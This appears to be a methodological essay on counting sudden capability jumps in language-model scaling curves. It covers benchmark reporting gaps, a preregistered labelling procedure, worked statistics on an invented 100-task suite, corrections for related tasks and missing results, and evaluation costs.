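According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but they report far less consistently on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety and fairness. Even when developers report capability results, they naturally put the best ones first in their announcements. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with three benchmarks on which the model scored 98% or more.

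Outsiders seldom check these scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the model-benchmark pairs with a result, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%, which could be enough to move a model from "near chance" to "above chance". The database's field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, perhaps partly because its sources rarely record such plans.

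Even with a complete set of scores, outsiders need each model's size or training compute to plot a scaling curve. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for public estimates of training compute for 62 selected systems. He found estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but none for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026 in his sample. Although the sample is not a census, it suggests that outsiders who want to count jumps will mostly have to use open models.

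### A procedure for counting jumps

Researchers have to set the rules for counting jumps before they see the scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of whether benchmarks measure one ability or several, is an example from a related field. It kept a benchmark only if at least 60 models had a score on it, and a model only if it had scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks. The researchers fixed both limits before looking at any score. Of 548 configurations, 421 passed, but only 96 had a score on every benchmark in the final analysis, and the researchers limit their claims to those 96. Fixing the limits in advance stopped them from choosing benchmarks based on their results, though it couldn't affect which tests other people had decided to run.

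For jumps, a workable procedure might look like this:

1. List every task, and decide what counts as one task when a test has several parts.
2. Choose a model family with known training compute and closely spaced sizes. Eight models, each with three times the compute of the one before, cover a range of about 2,000-fold.
3. Fix the prompts and metrics, and use them for every size.
4. Write a numerical rule for each label, including the null results.
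5. Use enough questions for the rule to work.
6. Train each size more than once if possible. If not, test a second model family.
7. Publish every curve, along with the models' answers.
8. Give the share of jumps with an interval, under several definitions and with more than one denominator.

The third step is hard because a model's score can depend heavily on the prompt format. Liang and colleagues found that OPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible ending appeared in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the endings appeared in one prompt. The same model family could therefore have a flat curve in one format and a rising curve in the other. They also found that the best format differs between models, so using the same prompt for every model may not test them all fairly. It seems safer to fix two or three formats beforehand and publish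 the curves for all of them.

For the fourth step, a team could apply the following rules in order. The rule for a jump comes from the invented registered report.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Jump | At least four models within 5 points of chance, then a score 30 points above chance after at most a tenfold increase in compute |
| Flat | Every model within 5 points of chance |
| Worsening | The largest model at least 5 points below the smallest |
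| Smooth | The largest model at least 5 points above the smallest |
| Too noisy | Everything else |

Each task needs enough questions that guessing rarely produces a score outside these limits. On 500 questions with four options each, a model that guesses scores more than 5 percentage points from chance about 1% of the time. With eight guessing models, about 8% of truly flat tasks would have at least one such score and could lose their label. With 1,000 questions, the share of flat tasks affected falls to about 0.2%.

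### The procedure on 100 invented tasks

Suppose a team follows this procedure on a suite of 100 tasks and finds that performance jumps on 18, improves smoothly on 41, stays flat on 27, gets worse on five and is too noisy to classify on nine. The share of jumps is 18%. If the team leaves out the 27 flat tasks, the share is 18 of 73, or 25%. If it counts only the 59 tasks on which performance jumped or improved smoothly, the share is 31%.

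The team can give an interval for a share p of n tasks with Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts than a simple margin on either side:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. For 18 jumps in 100 tasks, this gives 12% to 27%.

The definition of a jump matters at least as much as the denominator. In the next table, the team relabels the same tasks under three other definitions. The two looser definitions count some smooth tasks as jumps. The strictest requires the jump to appear in a second model family too.

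| Definition of a jump | Jumps | Share of all 100 tasks | Share without the 27 flat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points within a tenfold increase | 18 | 18% (12% to 27%) | 25% (16% to 36%) |
| 20 points within a tenfold increase | 26 | 26% (18% to 35%) | 36% (26% to 47%) |
| 30 points within a hundredfold increase | 34 | 34% (25% to 44%) | 47% (36% to 58%) |
| 30 points within a tenfold increase, in both families | 12 | 12% (7% to 20%) | 16% (10% to 27%) |

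The same suite can therefore give figures from 12% to 47%, each correct under its own definition of a jump. A team that published only the 47% would be reporting selectively, even if it put all 100 curves in an appendix. If the team had chosen a main definition beforehand, readers would know which figure to start from.

### Related tasks and the missing population

The intervals assume that the 100 tasks are independent, but suites often contain groups of closely related tasks. In the BIG-bench records that Ye and colleagues used, the 313 entries they call tasks are parts of only 134 original tasks. HELM treats MMLU as one scenario, while Wei's list of emergent abilities counts each MMLU subject separately. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) notes that RAFT, another HELM scenario, also consists of several datasets.

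Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks in the invented suite are subjects from one exam, and ten of the 18 jumps are among them. The other 80 tasks have eight jumps, or 10%. If the team counts the whole exam as one task that jumped, the share of tasks that jumped falls from 18% to 11% (9 of 81).

Related tasks also make the interval too narrow. If tasks come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results within a group, then n tasks carry about as much information as

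n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tasks are worth about 33, and the interval around 18% widens from 12–27% to 9–34%.

Deciding what counts as one task is partly a matter of judgment. Reuel and colleagues sort results into levels that include families of benchmarks, single benchmarks and parts of a benchmark, so a team could at least state the level at which it counts. Lin and Lin instead give each benchmark a weight based on how similar its description is to the others. They score the similarity of each pair of descriptions, with 1 meaning identical, and divide 1 by the sum of a benchmark's similarities to every entry on the list, including itself. Two benchmarks with identical descriptions that are very different from all the others each get a weight of about one half.

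When Lin and Lin deliberately listed some benchmarks several times, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under this method, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The method's weights barely changed how well the ranking predicted results on other benchmarks, so they protect against duplicates without obviously making the ranking more accurate. Two benchmarks with similar descriptions may also have quite different scaling curves, so when counting jumps it would be sensible to report the share with and without weights.

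A bigger problem is that there is no complete list of tasks to sample from. To build HELM, Liang and colleagues started from the subject areas of a 2022 conference on language processing. They kept tasks that English text models could attempt and that mattered directly to users, then chose datasets based on coverage and their own resources. They point out that some uses of language models become imaginable only once the technology exists. HELM's six core kinds of task don't include arithmetic, which produced GPT-3's best-known jump. Its scenarios do include TruthfulQA, whose builders filtered questions against GPT-3.

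The share of tasks that show jumps in HELM would therefore apply only to the uses its researchers chose, just as the share in a suite of hard tasks applies only to hard tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval around that share, but the result still wouldn't apply to other kinds of tasks. An evaluator with a specific purpose is better off because they can define a smaller population, such as every test that a company's safety policy requires, and run all of it.

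### Correcting for results that are missing

If nobody can run the full list, statistics might seem to offer a way to estimate what is missing. The check for publication bias that Liu and colleagues ran on their own results shows how far this can go. For each task, they estimated the benefit of a design choice, allowing for model size and the amount of training data. They then used a standard method called PET-PEESE, which in its simpler form fits a line:

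estimated benefit = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. If uncertain estimates tend to be larger, β₁ is positive, and β₀ is the benefit that a perfectly precise estimate would show. Suppose three tasks show benefits of 2, 3 and 5 points, with standard errors of 0.5, 1 and 2. The average benefit is 3.3 points, but the corrected benefit is 1 point, which is where the line through the three results meets a standard error of zero. The other form of the method uses the square of the standard error instead.

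After correction, rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order, added 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.2. RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, added 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.8). Grouped-query attention, which saves memory, added 3.4 points (0.6 to 6.3). The appendix also gives an estimate of 5.4 points for an older way of representing word order, but its interval runs from −7.2 to 17.9. Each figure comes from only six tasks, and the table gives only the corrected values, so readers can't see how much the correction changed them.

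With this method, a real difference can also look like bias. If a design choice helps more on coding than on other tasks, and coding scores are noisier, the line will slope upwards even without selection.

The method's main limitation for counting jumps is that it needs an estimate and a standard error for every result, which unreported tasks and models lack.

Correction is more useful within a complete suite, where it can adjust for mistakes in the labels. Let d be the chance that the procedure detects a real jump, and f the chance that it finds a jump where there is none. Then

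true share = (observed share − f) / (d − f)

If the observed share is 18%, d is 90% and f is 5%, the true share is about 15%. A team could estimate d and f by running its rules on simulated curves whose shapes it knows. This calculation works because the team has a label for all 100 tasks, even if some are wrong.

### The cost of testing everything

HELM required 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, with 17.4 million queries in total. The commercial models cost $38,001 in fees, and the open ones took about 19,500 GPU hours. The invented study, with 100 tasks, eight models and five prompts, would need 4,000 runs. At 1,000 questions per task, that makes 4 million queries, under a quarter of HELM's total. Prices have changed since 2022, and models that reason at length before answering produce far more text per question, so HELM's fees and GPU hours are only a rough guide.

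Training takes much more compute than testing, but closely spaced sizes add less than they might seem to. If each model takes three times the compute of the one before, the seven smaller models together take about half as much as the largest, so a company already planning to train the largest could train the whole family with about 50% more compute. Training the seven smaller models a second time would add another 50%. Repeating the largest model would take the most compute, and many of the published jumps occur at that size.

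Researchers often use a smaller suite because full coverage takes a lot of computing. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) used the ten scenarios in HELM-lite instead of all 42 in HELM for this reason. HELM-lite also differs in content from the original core. It includes translation, which Liang and colleagues had left out as unsuitable for English models, and omits TruthfulQA, the source of one of the eight jumps in the main figure of the 2022 survey.

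A small suite can work well for ranking models or predicting their scores. When Lin and Lin expanded a set of ten chosen benchmarks to their full collection, the correlation between their ranking of models and the rankings on other benchmarks rose only from about 0.80 to 0.84. Ye and colleagues built small subsets of BIG-bench by grouping similar tasks and keeping one near the centre of each group, and these subsets were competitive at predicting scores on the remaining tasks. But neither test measured whether the small suite had the same share of jumps as the large one. Tasks near the centre of a group are typical, and jumps may be more or less common among unusual tasks.

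Choosing tasks that separate models well could badly distort the estimated share of tasks that jump. Suppose the team with 100 tasks keeps the 30 on which its models' scores differ most, and these include 15 of the 18 jumps. Anyone who uses this subset will estimate that half of all tasks jump. If the team draws 30 tasks at random, it should expect five or six jumps. With five, the estimated share is 17%, with an interval from 7% to 34%. The team can narrow this wide interval by drawing more tasks, but testing more models on the selected 30 would not correct the 50% estimate.
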